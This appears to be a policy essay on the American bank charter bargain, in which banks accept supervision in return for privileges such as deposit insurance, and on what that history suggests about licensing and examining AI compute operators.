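# Public privileges in exchange for supervision: the bank charter bargain and what it could mean for AI compute operators

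## What are bank supervision and compute operators?

Bank supervision is the continuing oversight of individual banks by government officials, who read a bank's internal records, question its staff and press its managers to fix problems. In the United States, a bank also needs a charter, a revocable government grant that creates the bank or permits it to operate. Supervised banks get deposit insurance, loans from the central bank and access to its payment system. This arrangement can be read as a bargain in which banks accept supervision in exchange for privileges that only the state can give.

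Compute operators are the firms that own or run large clusters of AI chips, whether they rent the chips out or use them themselves. Training the most capable AI models takes enormous computing power, so these firms are well placed to know who is training large models and to protect the trained models from theft. Some researchers therefore want governments to give compute operators legal duties. If a government also wanted to send in examiners, as it does with banks, would it have to offer the operators something in return, and what could it offer?

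### The three federal supervisors

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. States charter the other banks, most of which have both a state and a federal supervisor. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the state-chartered banks that have joined it as members, along with the holding companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises the insured state-chartered banks that are not Federal Reserve members. State and federal examiners visit these banks together or take turns, according to *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

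In *Why Supervise Banks?*, the legal scholar Lev Menand (2021) describes bank supervision as continuous, specific to each firm and mostly private. Most federal agencies, by contrast, govern mainly by making rules and bringing cases. A rule applies to a whole industry, and the agency usually has to publish a draft and take comments first. A case concerns something a particular firm has already done. A bank supervisor can object to a practice that no written rule forbids, before any harm occurs. The banking agencies may act against any "unsafe or unsound" practice that a bank has engaged in, or that they reasonably believe it is about to engage in, and Congress left them to decide what the phrase covers. Disputes rarely reach a court, which Menand explains by saying that the agencies' powers are so extensive that they seldom have to use them.

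### How an examination works

The OCC normally inspects a new national bank at least 14 days before it opens, again within six months, and in full within a year. After that, under the OCC's handbook for examiners, *Bank Supervision Process* (2018), each bank receives a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months if it has less than $3 billion in assets, enough capital, good ratings and no recent trouble. OCC teams work full time at the largest banks and examine them continuously.

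An examination opens with a meeting where the examiner in charge tells the bank's managers what the team will look at and who will do what. By statute, the team has "prompt and unrestricted access" to the bank's officers, directors and employees, and to documents of any type. Examiners work through a core set of questions, investigate further if an answer worries them, and may then check the underlying records to see whether the bank's own controls work as managers claim. A bank that stalls risks enforcement action, and a person who obstructs an examination can face criminal prosecution. The OCC also objects to chat software that permanently deletes messages, because examiners could not read them later.

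At the exit meeting, the examiners present their findings, give provisional ratings and ask managers to commit to fixing any problems. The ratings cover capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The board of directors then receives a written report and meets with the examiner in charge to discuss it. The report and ratings are confidential, except for one rating of how well the bank serves its local communities.

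The most important finding in practice is the "matter requiring attention", or MRA, a written notice of a problem that the bank has to correct. An MRA sets out the concern, its cause, its likely consequences, the corrective action examiners expect and management's commitment, with dates and the names of the people responsible. Under the OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), an internal manual, examiners must confirm that the correction works before they close the matter. The OCC (2026) did not publish this manual until August 2026, which suggests how private the process is.

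If the bank does not fix the problem, the OCC can take progressively stronger action. The OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026) describes the usual order of these steps, though the agency may skip some when it has legal grounds.

| Response | Usual trigger | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | A weakness too small for an MRA; the bank need not act | No |
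| Matter requiring attention | Imprudent conduct that has materially harmed the bank's finances or could reasonably be expected to, or a substantive breach of banking law | No |
| Memorandum of understanding | Failure to correct an MRA in good time | Typically not |
| Cease-and-desist order | An unsafe or unsound practice, a substantive breach of law, or a breach of an earlier order | Generally yes |

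A federal court can enforce a cease-and-desist order, and a bank that breaks one may have to pay a fine. If the breach is willful, the OCC can put the bank into receivership, which removes it from its owners' control. The OCC can also do this when a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets or less. According to Menand, the agencies also hold in reserve the power to remove executives, claw back bonuses, halt dividends, end a bank's deposit insurance and revoke its charter. The Federal Reserve can refuse a bank a loan without giving a reason. Several of the heaviest penalties take away something that the state provides. A supervisor of compute operators would have nothing comparable to take away unless Congress or an agency first created it.

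How much freedom examiners should have is in dispute. On November 2, 2026, a joint OCC and FDIC rule took effect that defines "unsafe or unsound practice" in regulation for the first time. According to the OCC's summary, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a practice now qualifies only if it has caused material financial harm or is likely to, not if such harm is merely possible. The rule also narrows the grounds for an MRA. The Federal Reserve did not join, but it has adopted similar standards through guidance, which is easier to reverse than a rule.

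In public comments summarized by the agencies in the Federal Register (2026), supporters of the new standard argued that MRAs had moved decisions out of public rulemaking and into private talks with individual banks. Opponents replied that rules had failed to keep up with fast-changing products in the 2008 financial crisis, and that weak procedures often give early warning of losses. The agencies answered that their own experience did not support the claim about early warning. Examiners keep wide discretion over ratings under the new standard, but a government that copied the American model today would adopt a narrower version than existed a few years ago.

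### Who the compute operators are

The best-known compute operators are the large cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent computing power to other firms. Smaller AI clouds such as CoreWeave also rent out computing power but offer a narrower range of services. Some AI developers, such as Meta, are compute operators too, because they train models on their own clusters. An AI developer that rents all its chips is not a compute operator, although the firm it rents from is.

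Most writing on the subject uses the term "compute provider", usually to mean a cloud company. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) starts from that meaning but suggests it could be desirable to include technology companies that use large clusters internally. The wider definition seems right for supervision, because a developer could otherwise avoid the examiners by building its own data center.

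*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) makes the fullest case for involving compute operators in AI regulation. It gives them four jobs: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and acting against customers who break the rules. Under such a scheme, the operator would watch its customers, and an examiner would check how well it did so.

- **Customers.** Who is renting large amounts of computing power, and how did the operator confirm it? Banks already face a version of this. In every examination cycle the OCC must review a bank's program against money laundering and test transactions to see whether the program works.
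- **Model weights.** These are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. An examiner could ask who has access to the machines that hold them, and whether anyone has tried to break in.
- **Large training runs.** According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, operators could tell whether a job is training a model or running a finished one, and how much computing power it has used. They could do this largely from information they already have, without reading the customer's confidential data.

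The size of a training run is at best a rough guide to what the finished model can do. An examiner who wanted to know more would need the developer's own tests, or access to data that customers expect the operator to keep private. *Governing Through the Cloud* treats this conflict between confidentiality and risk reduction as a critical challenge for the whole approach.

The banking standard of harm would also need rewriting. Bank examiners now ask mainly whether a practice threatens the bank's own finances or the deposit insurance fund. Even a serious computer security weakness supports an MRA on that ground only if it could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm. But a compute operator could lose a customer's model weights to a foreign government and remain solvent while others suffered the damage.

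As of early December 2026, no US law appears to require compute operators, as such, to be licensed or examined. They must follow the same export, environmental and building rules as other firms. *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported in September that Congress expected no vote on AI regulation soon, while the House was about to vote on shielding residents from data center costs. In November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) covered a bill from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer that would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. The reports would not cover customer files or training runs.

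The closest existing power to supervise compute operators may come from banking law. When a contractor performs a function for a bank, the OCC can examine that work and the contractor's records of it, on a cycle of two to four years. Such contractors can include a cloud company that runs part of a bank's operations. But the OCC can examine only the company's services to the bank, not the AI models that other customers train in the same building.

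### Wills's case for supervising developers

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research organization GovAI, Peter Wills makes the most developed argument for bringing bank-style supervision to AI. The essay is about AI developers, not compute operators.

Wills reduces supervision to the power to gather information and the discretion to act on it. Officials could read internal documents, interview staff at every level and sit in on meetings. At first they might mostly spread good safety practices between developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a license. With supervision, a government need not write detailed rules for a technology it does not yet understand. It can build expertise first, and it can learn about systems that a developer uses internally and has never announced.

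Wills accepts that supervision carries risks. Officials may grow too close to firms that could pay them far more, may use their discretion arbitrarily, or may gradually widen their remit. A supervisor's files would also be an attractive target for hackers. Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore argues that a government should use supervision only where no other form of regulation would achieve the goal, where supervision could achieve it, and where the goal matters more than the dangers of official discretion. Wills concludes that supervising frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, meets these conditions.

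The case for supervising compute operators is less clear than the case for supervising developers. Congress could probably write an ordinary rule that requires operators to identify large customers or report training runs above a certain size, with audits to check compliance. Protecting model weights is a better candidate for supervision, because attackers change their methods and a fixed checklist soon goes out of date. So the argument for supervising developers may apply to part of what compute operators do, but someone would have to make that case separately.

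In Wills's proposal, the supervised firm also receives permission to carry on its business. Congress would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Congress could try the same with compute operators, within the Fourth Amendment's limits on government inspections. But operators already run their data centers without such permission, so they would have strong reason to oppose a law that prohibited them from doing so unless they accepted supervision.

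## What do banks receive from the state, and what do they give in return?

*Are Banks Special?* (Corrigan, 1983) is the best-known statement of the bank bargain. Corrigan wrote it for the 1982 annual report of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where he was president. He identified three jobs that banks do for the rest of the economy. They issue accounts that customers can cash at full value on demand or transfer to someone else. They are the backup source of cash for all other firms. They also carry the central bank's monetary policy into the economy.

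All three jobs depend on public confidence, because a bank makes loans that last for years with money its depositors can withdraw today. The state supports that confidence with a safety net of deposit insurance and central-bank loans, which it offered only to banks. Corrigan wrote that this safety net "implies unique public responsibilities on the part of banks". Under his proposal, any institution eligible to issue accounts with money that can be withdrawn on demand would get deposit insurance and access to the discount window and the Federal Reserve's payment services, and would have to hold reserves. He argued that if the state could no longer keep banks separate from other firms, it should either give the safety net to every institution that does a bank's job or abolish it.

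*After the Crisis* (McKinley 2015), a Mercatus Center paper, describes Corrigan's arrangement as a quid pro quo. Banks got the safety net in return for accepting supervision, reserve requirements, limits on their lines of business and, at the time, ceilings on the interest they could pay. McKinley also counts bailouts among the benefits, although the government decides on those only when a bank is close to failing.

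Supervision may be partly a benefit to banks as well as a cost. In *Are Banks Special?*, Corrigan (2000) counted heightened supervision as part of the safety net. Laurence Meyer, then a Federal Reserve governor, did the same in *The Modernization of Financial Services Legislation* (1999), reasoning that customers feel more confident about dealing with a supervised bank. So some of what a bank spends on supervision probably earns it customers' trust.

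### What each privilege is worth

Deposit insurance repays customers if their bank fails. In 2010 Congress permanently set the standard limit at $250,000 for each depositor at each bank. In return, the FDIC charges each bank a premium on its total assets minus its tangible equity, which is roughly everything the bank has funded with borrowed money. Under the schedule it adopted for 2023, the rate ran from 2.5 to 42 cents a year per $100, with riskier banks paying more. From 1996 to 2006 most banks paid nothing, because the insurance fund was already above its target.

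The main benefit to the bank is cheaper funding. A depositor below the insurance limit has little reason to ask whether the bank is sound, and so doesn't demand a higher interest rate for the risk. Meyer called this an unintended subsidy, since the government's aim was to stabilize banks and protect their customers. It is hard to say how much of the subsidy a bank keeps. Competition leads banks to pass part of it on to depositors and borrowers. Another part goes to the bank's first shareholders, because the share price rises to reflect it. People who buy the shares later pay that higher price, so they may earn only an ordinary return, but they would still lose money if the state took the privilege away.

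Through the discount window, the Federal Reserve lends cash to banks against collateral. A bank that can borrow against its long-term assets can wait instead of selling them in a panic, possibly at a large loss. Most banks rarely use the window, and much of its value comes from knowing they can. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, discount window lending rose within a week from about $5 billion to about $153 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's balance sheet.

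A master account lets a bank settle payments directly at the Federal Reserve. A payment company without one has to go through a bank that has one, which can be slower and cost more. Some institutions without federal deposit insurance also have master accounts. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, counts 357 of them, mostly foreign banks and state credit unions, which make up about 4 percent of all account holders.

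Federal law also preempts some state laws for national banks. Under a test that Congress wrote into statute in 2010, a state consumer finance law is preempted if it would prevent or significantly interfere with a national bank's use of its powers. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court told lower courts to apply this test by comparing the state law with those in its earlier cases, so a bank can't always know in advance which state laws it may ignore. The rule for interest rates, a valuable part of the privilege, is clearer. Since a 1978 Supreme Court decision, a national bank has been able to charge out-of-state customers the rates its home state allows. Congress gave state-chartered insured banks much the same right in 1980, so a bank no longer needs a national charter to get it.

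FinRegRag's *On Bargains Coaseian and Faustian* describes another benefit that banks receive from the state, which is protection from new competitors. A new competitor also needs a charter, and barriers to entry have historically reduced the number of new banks. This makes existing charters more valuable, but the weaker competition leaves customers worse off.

### What banks give up

Besides opening its books to examiners, a bank has to follow capital rules, which require it to fund a minimum share of its assets with shareholders' money, or equity. Equity absorbs losses before the insurance fund does. Owners would often prefer to use more deposits, which are cheaper. Suppose the rules make a bank hold $9 of equity for every $100 of assets when its owners would have chosen $8. If shareholders expect a 10 percent return and deposits cost 3 percent, the extra dollar of equity costs the bank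 7 cents a year. The true cost is probably lower, because more equity makes the bank a safer investment, so its shareholders may accept a smaller return.

Banks also accept limits on what else they and their owners can do. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 let banks share a parent company with securities firms and insurers, but kept banking largely separate from ordinary commerce. The terms of the bargain have changed over time. The government phased out ceilings on deposit interest, and in 2020 the Federal Reserve cut reserve requirements to zero.

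Why should these duties come with the safety net at all? Meyer gave an economic reason. Insured depositors stop watching the bank, so its managers can take bigger risks without paying more to borrow. Shareholders keep the profits if the risks pay off, while taxpayers may bear part of the losses if they don't. Supervisors then do some of the watching that depositors would otherwise have done. On this view the privilege itself creates part of the risk, and a government that extended the safety net to new firms would have to extend supervision to them as well. (Menand has a rival theory, which starts from the banks' power to create money.)

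McKinley doubts that the link holds in practice. During the crisis of 2007 to 2009, the government extended the safety net to a wide range of nonbank firms. McKinley concludes that banks are not special, and would limit the safety net to small depositors. The rescues weaken the bargain because a firm that expects the government to save it anyway has less reason to accept a bank's duties beforehand.

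### Access can come in grades

The state can offer part of the package, and can make a privilege easier to get for firms under closer supervision. Since 2022 the Federal Reserve has sorted applicants for its accounts into three tiers. Applicants with federal deposit insurance are in Tier 1 and get the lightest review. Uninsured applicants are in Tier 2 if they have a federal bank supervisor and any holding company is under Federal Reserve oversight. All other legally eligible applicants are in Tier 3 and get the strictest review. The Federal Reserve Board's *Proposed Revisions to the Federal Reserve Policy on Payment System Risk* explains that insured institutions follow a comprehensive set of federal rules, and that detailed information about them is usually easy to get.

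Few firms outside Tier 1 have obtained a master account. Between December 2022 and May 2026, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing, three Tier 3 applicants received one and no Tier 2 applicant did. About half of the Tier 3 applicants withdrew or were turned down, and some have waited for years. The same briefing notes that the Federal Reserve can refuse a risky applicant, but running the payment system gives it no authority to regulate the firms it lets in. A government that offered a benefit to compute operators would likewise have to impose the duty to accept examiners separately.

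Custodia, a Wyoming bank that focuses on crypto, applied for a master account at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City and for membership in the Federal Reserve, which would have made the Federal Reserve its federal supervisor. The Federal Reserve rejected both. Custodia sued, and a district court held that the Kansas City bank did not have to grant an account to every legally eligible applicant. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit agreed, and in March 2026 it declined to rehear the case.

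In July Custodia took the dispute to the Supreme Court, complaining that earlier rulings had given the Federal Reserve "unbounded, unreviewable discretion" (Campbell, 2026, *Custodia asks Supreme Court to rule on Fed master account*). The Court declined to hear the case on November 16, 2026 (ABA Banking Journal, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court denies petition to review Federal Reserve master account lawsuit*). That leaves the Tenth Circuit's ruling in force, though the Supreme Court has not endorsed it. The American Bankers Association, the trade group that publishes ABA Banking Journal, had filed a brief supporting the Federal Reserve, arguing that removing the discretion would endanger the payment system. Its members also have a commercial interest in keeping direct access scarce.

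In May 2026 the Federal Reserve Board (2026) asked for comments on a proposal to offer firms like Custodia a smaller privilege. This "payment account", often called a "skinny" master account, would do little except clear and settle payments. The proposal would not change who is legally eligible for an account. The terms below come mainly from the staff memo by Hinkle, Natoli and colleagues (2026), in *Request for Comment on Proposed Establishment of a Payment Account*.

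| Term | Master account | Proposed payment account |
|---|---|---|
| Discount window | Open to eligible holders | Closed |
| Overdrafts during the day | Possible for eligible holders | None; the system would reject the payment |
| Interest on balances | Yes, for eligible holders | No |
| Balance at close of business | No standard cap | Based on expected payments, up to $1 billion |
| Network used for most payroll and bill payments | Available | Not available directly |
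| Review of an application | Often slow for uninsured firms | Normally within 90 days of a complete file |

The staff's reasons closely follow the logic of the bargain. Most payment account holders would probably be uninsured and answer to a variety of supervisors. The regional Reserve Banks rely mostly on supervisory information to judge whether a borrower can repay, and they might not have it for many of these firms. Hinkle and colleagues therefore recommended that the Federal Reserve not lend to payment account holders at all, though they acknowledged that discount window loans to sound firms could limit disruption when markets are under stress.

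The public response divided mostly by industry. An earlier version drew 72 comment letters. Crypto and payment firms generally supported the idea and asked for more services, while traditional banks asked for tighter limits. *Community banks push back on Fed's 'skinny' account proposal* (Volkova, 2026) reports that more than two dozen community banks then objected to the May proposal because they feared it would put them at a competitive disadvantage. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, voted against the proposal, saying it had too few safeguards against money laundering and terrorist financing.

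The White House wants the Federal Reserve to consider going further. An executive order issued the day before the proposal asked it to assess options for widening access for financial technology firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *Federal Reserve Requests Comments on Proposal Detailing Payment Account*. The Federal Reserve had 120 days to report, but PYMNTS's *Fed Deadline Passes as Payment Access Debate Continues* (2026) found no public conclusions when that period ended in September. American Banker's *Fed advances 'skinny' payment accounts for nonbanks* reported that Christopher Waller, the governor who leads the Federal Reserve's work on payments, has said the new account could be final before the end of 2026. In early December the proposal still appeared to be pending. The Board has encouraged the Reserve Banks to pause decisions on Tier 3 applicants in the meantime, and its staff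 expected the pause to end by December 31.

Kraken, a crypto firm with a Wyoming bank charter, already has something similar. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve gave it a limited account for a 12-month trial. A time limit like this could be useful in other fields, because the firm has to satisfy officials again to keep the benefit.

These cases are also some evidence that firms will accept supervision to get a privilege. In December 2025 the OCC conditionally approved trust bank charters for five firms offering crypto services, including Circle, Ripple and Paxos. According to the Congressional Research Service, eligibility for a master account is one incentive to seek a charter. But these firms chose to apply, presumably because they stood to gain more than most, so their applications are weak evidence of how many others would accept the same terms.

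### The bargain as an inequality

A firm will accept the bargain, and stay in it, if

B − F − C > O

B is the yearly value of the privileges to the firm. F is what the firm pays each year in premiums and fees. C is the yearly cost of supervision, including compliance staff, time spent with examiners and changes that officials demand. O is the outside option, or what the firm could earn by declining the bargain. All four must be measured from the same baseline, which here is the profit the firm would make from its existing business with no privileges and no supervision.

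As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a bank has $10 billion of insured deposits, which fund nearly all its loans. Insurance and the rest of the safety net let it borrow at 0.5 percentage points below the market rate, so B is $50 million a year. The insurance premium is 5 cents per $100, applied to deposits for simplicity, so F is $5 million. Compliance and examinations cost $13 million, and the capital rules cost $7 million at the 7 cents per $100 worked out above, so C is $20 million. If the bank gave up its charter, it could earn an extra $10 million a year in businesses that are closed to banks, so O is $10 million.

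The bargain leaves the bank with $25 million a year, $15 million more than its best alternative. The funding advantage could shrink, for example if depositors find other safe places for their money.

| Funding advantage (percentage points) | B ($ million) | B − F − C ($ million) | Compared with O = $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 25 | Bank stays |
| 0.40 | 40 | 15 | Bank stays |
| 0.35 | 35 | 10 | Bank is indifferent |
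| 0.30 | 30 | 5 | Bank leaves |
| 0.20 | 20 | −5 | Bank leaves |

At 0.30 points, the privileges are still worth more than they cost, but the bank leaves because it can do better elsewhere. A government that compares only the benefit with the cost of compliance would wrongly expect the bank to stay.

The $15 million margin in the first row also limits how demanding the supervisor can be. If new requirements add more than $15 million a year in costs, the bank will want to leave the bargain. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for a large bank as for a small one, so the bank's size also matters. Suppose the compliance cost C stays at $20 million but the bank has only $4 billion of deposits. Its funding advantage is worth $20 million and its premium costs $2 million, so it loses $2 million a year. A benefit that grows with the size of the firm will tend to attract the largest firms and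 put off smaller ones.

Real banks have less freedom than this. The law generally prohibits a firm from taking deposits without a charter, so a bank that gave up its charter would have to repay its depositors and find other funding. In terms of the inequality, the state supplies a benefit and also makes the outside option worse. But prohibition has limits. In the 1970s, money market funds began to offer savers something close to a bank deposit, at higher interest rates than the law allowed banks to pay. Many banks also left the Federal Reserve in that period because membership cost them more than it was worth.

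### A charter worth keeping

The inequality explains why a bank accepts the bargain. To have a reason to behave well afterwards, the bank also needs something to lose, which is its charter value, the future profit that would disappear with the charter. In the example, the bank earns $15 million a year more than it could without the charter. If that continued indefinitely and the owners discounted future profits at 10 percent a year, the extra profit would be worth $150 million today.

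Suppose the managers could save $12 million, once, by hiding a serious problem from examiners. If there is a 10 percent chance that examiners find out and the bank loses its charter, the expected loss is $15 million, so hiding the problem doesn't pay. If the funding advantage falls to 0.40 points, the bank still wants its charter, but its yearly margin drops to $5 million and the charter's value to $50 million. The expected loss from hiding the problem is then $5 million, less than the $12 million saving. A bank can therefore gain from hiding problems well before it would choose to give up its charter.

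Michael Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used the value of bank charters to explain the American bank failures of the 1980s. Deposit insurance had given banks a reason to gamble since the 1930s, but few had failed before the 1980s. Keeley argued that limits on competition had made charters valuable, and bankers did not want to risk losing them. As states and Congress loosened the limits, charters lost value and gambling became more attractive.

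To test this, Keeley studied large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. He estimated their charter value by comparing the market value of their assets, inferred partly from share prices, with the value in their accounts. A company worth much more than its accounts suggested probably had valuable market power. Keeley found that this measure fell as states relaxed their restrictions on bank expansion. Companies that scored higher on it held more capital and paid lower interest on large certificates of deposit. Insurance didn't fully cover those certificates, so the lower rates suggest that buyers thought these banks were safer.

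The interest rates are the more convincing evidence, because share prices went into the measures of both charter value and capital, so the two could rise together even if banks were no more cautious. Later findings are mixed. Rebecca Demsetz, Marc Saidenberg and Philip Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, also found that banks with more valuable franchises held more capital and took less risk. But John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, showed that competition could reduce risk. Banks with market power charge borrowers more, and borrowers who owe more interest may take bigger gambles to pay it. Natalya Martynova, Lev Ratnovski and Razvan Vlahu (2020), in *Bank Profitability, Leverage Constraints, and Risk-Taking*, added that a profitable bank can borrow more and may use the money for risky side businesses.

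People probably take more care when they have something valuable to lose, but it's much less clear that a government should create that value by protecting firms from competition, which hurts customers and may not reduce risk. Charter value also disciplines a bank only if its managers believe the government would let it fail. In 1984 the government rescued Continental Illinois because it feared the effect of its failure on other institutions, so managers of a bank that size could reasonably doubt that they would ever lose the charter.

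### Five tests for a benefit

The bank bargain suggests five tests for any benefit that a government might offer in exchange for supervision.

1. The benefit is worth more to the firm than supervision costs it. Only the part that the firm keeps after competition counts, and the margin has to be wide enough for officials to make costly demands. The benefit might pass this test for a large firm and fail it for a small one.

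2. It continues over time. A bank gets cheaper funding every year that it keeps its charter. With a single payment or a permanent approval, the firm has most of the value on the first day and little reason to cooperate afterwards. The government could get around this by making the firm renew the approval, as with Kraken's 12-month account.

3. The government can withdraw it. The law has to allow this, and officials have to be willing to do it. They may hesitate if withdrawal would hurt people who depend on the firm, as they did with the largest banks. Benefits that come in grades help here, because officials can remove one service and leave the rest in place.

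4. It is hard to get elsewhere. Custodia could not buy a master account from a private seller, though a payment firm can get some of the same services through a partner bank. If a close substitute exists, the benefit is worth only what the firm saves by not using the substitute. The state can make a benefit scarcer by prohibiting alternatives, but then the firm is no longer making a free choice.

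5. It is connected to the risk that officials supervise. Deposit insurance makes depositors less watchful, which gives the insurer a reason to examine the bank. Without such a connection, officials can more easily use the benefit as leverage for unrelated aims. FinRegRag gives the example of Operation Choke Point, in which the Justice Department and the FDIC used their power over banks to put pressure on other industries that the banks served. Firms might still accept a benefit that failed this test, since it can be just as valuable to them. But they would have good reason to worry about what officials would ask for next.

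## Did banks accept supervision because of the privileges?

Banks today have both privileges and examiners, but that doesn't prove that they accepted supervision to get the privileges. The order of events is a problem for the simplest version of the bargain, in which banks accepted supervision in return for central bank loans and deposit insurance. Federal examiners began visiting national banks in the 1860s, but Congress did not create the Federal Reserve until 1913 or federal deposit insurance until 1933. The privilege national banks had before then was the right to issue paper money under a federal charter.

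### Bank notes and the tax of 1865

Before the Civil War, state-chartered banks supplied most of the country's paper money. Each bank issued its own notes, promising to pay the holder in gold or silver coin, and a merchant in another state might accept them only at a discount or not at all. As Federal Reserve History's *National Banking Acts of 1863 and 1864* explains, Congress wanted a uniform currency and more demand for the government debt that was funding the war, and it designed the national bank charter to achieve both.

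Investors who put up enough capital could apply for a charter. Their bank then bought Treasury bonds, deposited them with the government as security and received standard notes to lend out. It had to hold reserves of 15 or 25 percent, depending on its location, and could have only one office. According to the OCC's history of its founding, the plan included examiners from the start.

Hugh McCulloch, the first Comptroller of the Currency, had come to Washington to fight the law on behalf of a state-owned bank in Indiana. As Comptroller, he hoped that state banks would convert to national charters, because their managers had experience. The banks were slow to convert. Some did not want to swap a familiar name for "First National". Others objected to the capital requirement, to tougher federal oversight, or to losing business that state law allowed, such as lending on real estate.

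Supervision was therefore one of several drawbacks of a national charter, and the benefit was smaller than it looks because state banks could already issue notes. A national charter would make a bank's notes acceptable across the country, but that might not matter to a bank whose customers mostly lived nearby.

Congress responded by taxing the substitute, state bank notes, more heavily. It had put a 2 percent annual tax on them in 1863, and in March 1865 it passed a 10 percent tax, which applied from the following year. Suppose a bank lent $100 of its own notes for a year at 7 percent interest. It would keep $5 after a 2 percent tax but lose $3 after a 10 percent tax.

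| Year | Change in federal law | State bank notes in circulation ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1863 | National charter; 2 percent tax on state bank notes | 239 |
| 1864 | Detailed capital and reserve rules for national banks | 179 |
| 1865 | 10 percent tax on state bank notes | 143 |
| 1867 | No major change | 4 |

By the end of 1864, before the 10 percent tax, the Comptroller had granted 683 national charters, so the charter's privileges could attract several hundred banks with only mild pressure. But that total includes new banks, whose owners had no state bank business to give up, and McCulloch's difficulties suggest that established banks were harder to persuade.

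In *State Banks and the National Banking Acts*, Jaremski (2013) used the first complete census of the period's banks to measure their response. Between 1863 and 1870, 934 state banks converted to national charters and 263 closed, more than a fifth of the combined total. Because these totals cover the whole period, we can't tell from them how many banks would have converted without the tax. Jaremski blames the tax for the large number of closures and finds that the national capital requirements prevented many existing banks from converting. Many of the banks that closed probably could not survive the tax as state banks or meet the capital requirements for a national charter.

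A penalty on unsupervised compute operators could have the same side effect. If only large firms can meet the entry requirements, a penalty that makes operating unsupervised unprofitable will put small firms out of business instead of bringing them under supervision.

The penalty also weakened over time. The Supreme Court upheld the tax in 1869, but the tax applied to notes, not deposits. As customers began paying by check, a state bank could do well without issuing notes, and by 1900 state banks outnumbered national banks again.

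### How banks left the Federal Reserve

National banks have to belong to the Federal Reserve System, but state banks can choose. In the 1970s members could borrow at the discount window and got free services such as check clearing. In return they held reserves that earned no interest, while many states let nonmember banks earn interest on at least part of their reserves.

Rising interest rates made this arrangement much worse for banks without any change in the rules. A member bank with $10 million in reserves would have given up $500,000 a year if it could have earned 5 percent on the money elsewhere, and $1.2 million if it could have earned 12 percent. By March 1980 short-term Treasury securities paid more than 12 percent, according to Robinson's *Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act of 1980*.

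LeMaistre (1978), then chairman of the FDIC, told Congress in *Statement on Federal Reserve Membership Act of 1978* that 108 banks had left the Federal Reserve System since the beginning of 1977. Members' share of commercial bank deposits had fallen from 83 percent in 1965 to nearly 73 percent. By 1980, Robinson writes, fewer than 40 percent of banks were members. Because this minority still held most deposits, it must have included most of the big banks, which fits the earlier point that the same bargain can suit a large firm but not a small one.

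These banks were still supervised after they left the Federal Reserve System, though. A national bank had to switch to a state charter to leave. A state bank that left exchanged the Federal Reserve's examiners for the FDIC's and kept its deposit insurance. The withdrawals are good evidence that banks compare packages and will give up a privilege that costs too much, but they show little about whether banks would accept examiners in the first place, because every package on offer included them.

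Congress could have made membership more attractive, for example by paying interest on reserves or requiring less of them. LeMaistre thought this approach deserved sympathetic consideration. He strongly opposed imposing reserve requirements on every bank, arguing that the Federal Reserve could control the money supply without doing so. He had an institutional interest in the question, since his agency, the FDIC, supervised the insured banks that stayed out of the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve also had an interest, and for years had asked Congress to make membership compulsory. But the states feared for their own banking systems, and Congress never seriously considered the idea.

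The Monetary Control Act of 1980 required all depository institutions, including savings and loans and credit unions, to meet the Federal Reserve's reserve requirements, whether or not they were members of the Federal Reserve System. Nonmembers got eight years to adjust. In partial compensation, any institution that held these reserves could borrow at the discount window, which had previously been open only to members. The Act also required the Federal Reserve to charge for services such as check clearing, which members had previously received for free.

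The Act gave the newcomers one of the Federal Reserve's main privileges but left them under their existing supervisors, not the Federal Reserve's examiners. So even within banking, the agency that grants a privilege need not supervise the firm, provided another agency does.

In both 1865 and 1980, Congress made refusal costly or impossible after too few banks wanted what it had offered. American banking history does not show that a government can rely on rewards alone for long.

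### When the alternative disappears

Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley asked for bank supervision in 2008, although no new law required them to. They were investment banks, which trade securities and help companies raise money, and they relied on short-term loans that lenders could decline to renew. On September 15 a competitor, Lehman Brothers, filed for bankruptcy, and lenders began to lend less to the remaining firms. Six days later the Federal Reserve approved applications from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to become bank holding companies, which brought each group as a whole under its supervision.

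They could have done this years earlier, since each already owned a Utah bank with insured deposits, under an exemption that kept the parent from counting as a bank holding company. In calm markets they evidently preferred their freedom. In September 2008 the main change was in their outside option (O in the inequality), which for a few days looked like bankruptcy.

Exactly what they gained is less clear. Since March, both firms had been able to borrow from an emergency Federal Reserve program for securities dealers, so they already had a temporary source of central-bank cash. Lloyd Blankfein, Goldman's chief executive, said at the time that people would regard the firm as more secure under Federal Reserve supervision. This supports Corrigan and Meyer's view that supervision can itself be part of the benefit. An AI cloud provider might value examination for a similar reason, if customers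 with secrets to protect trusted the examiners' judgment.
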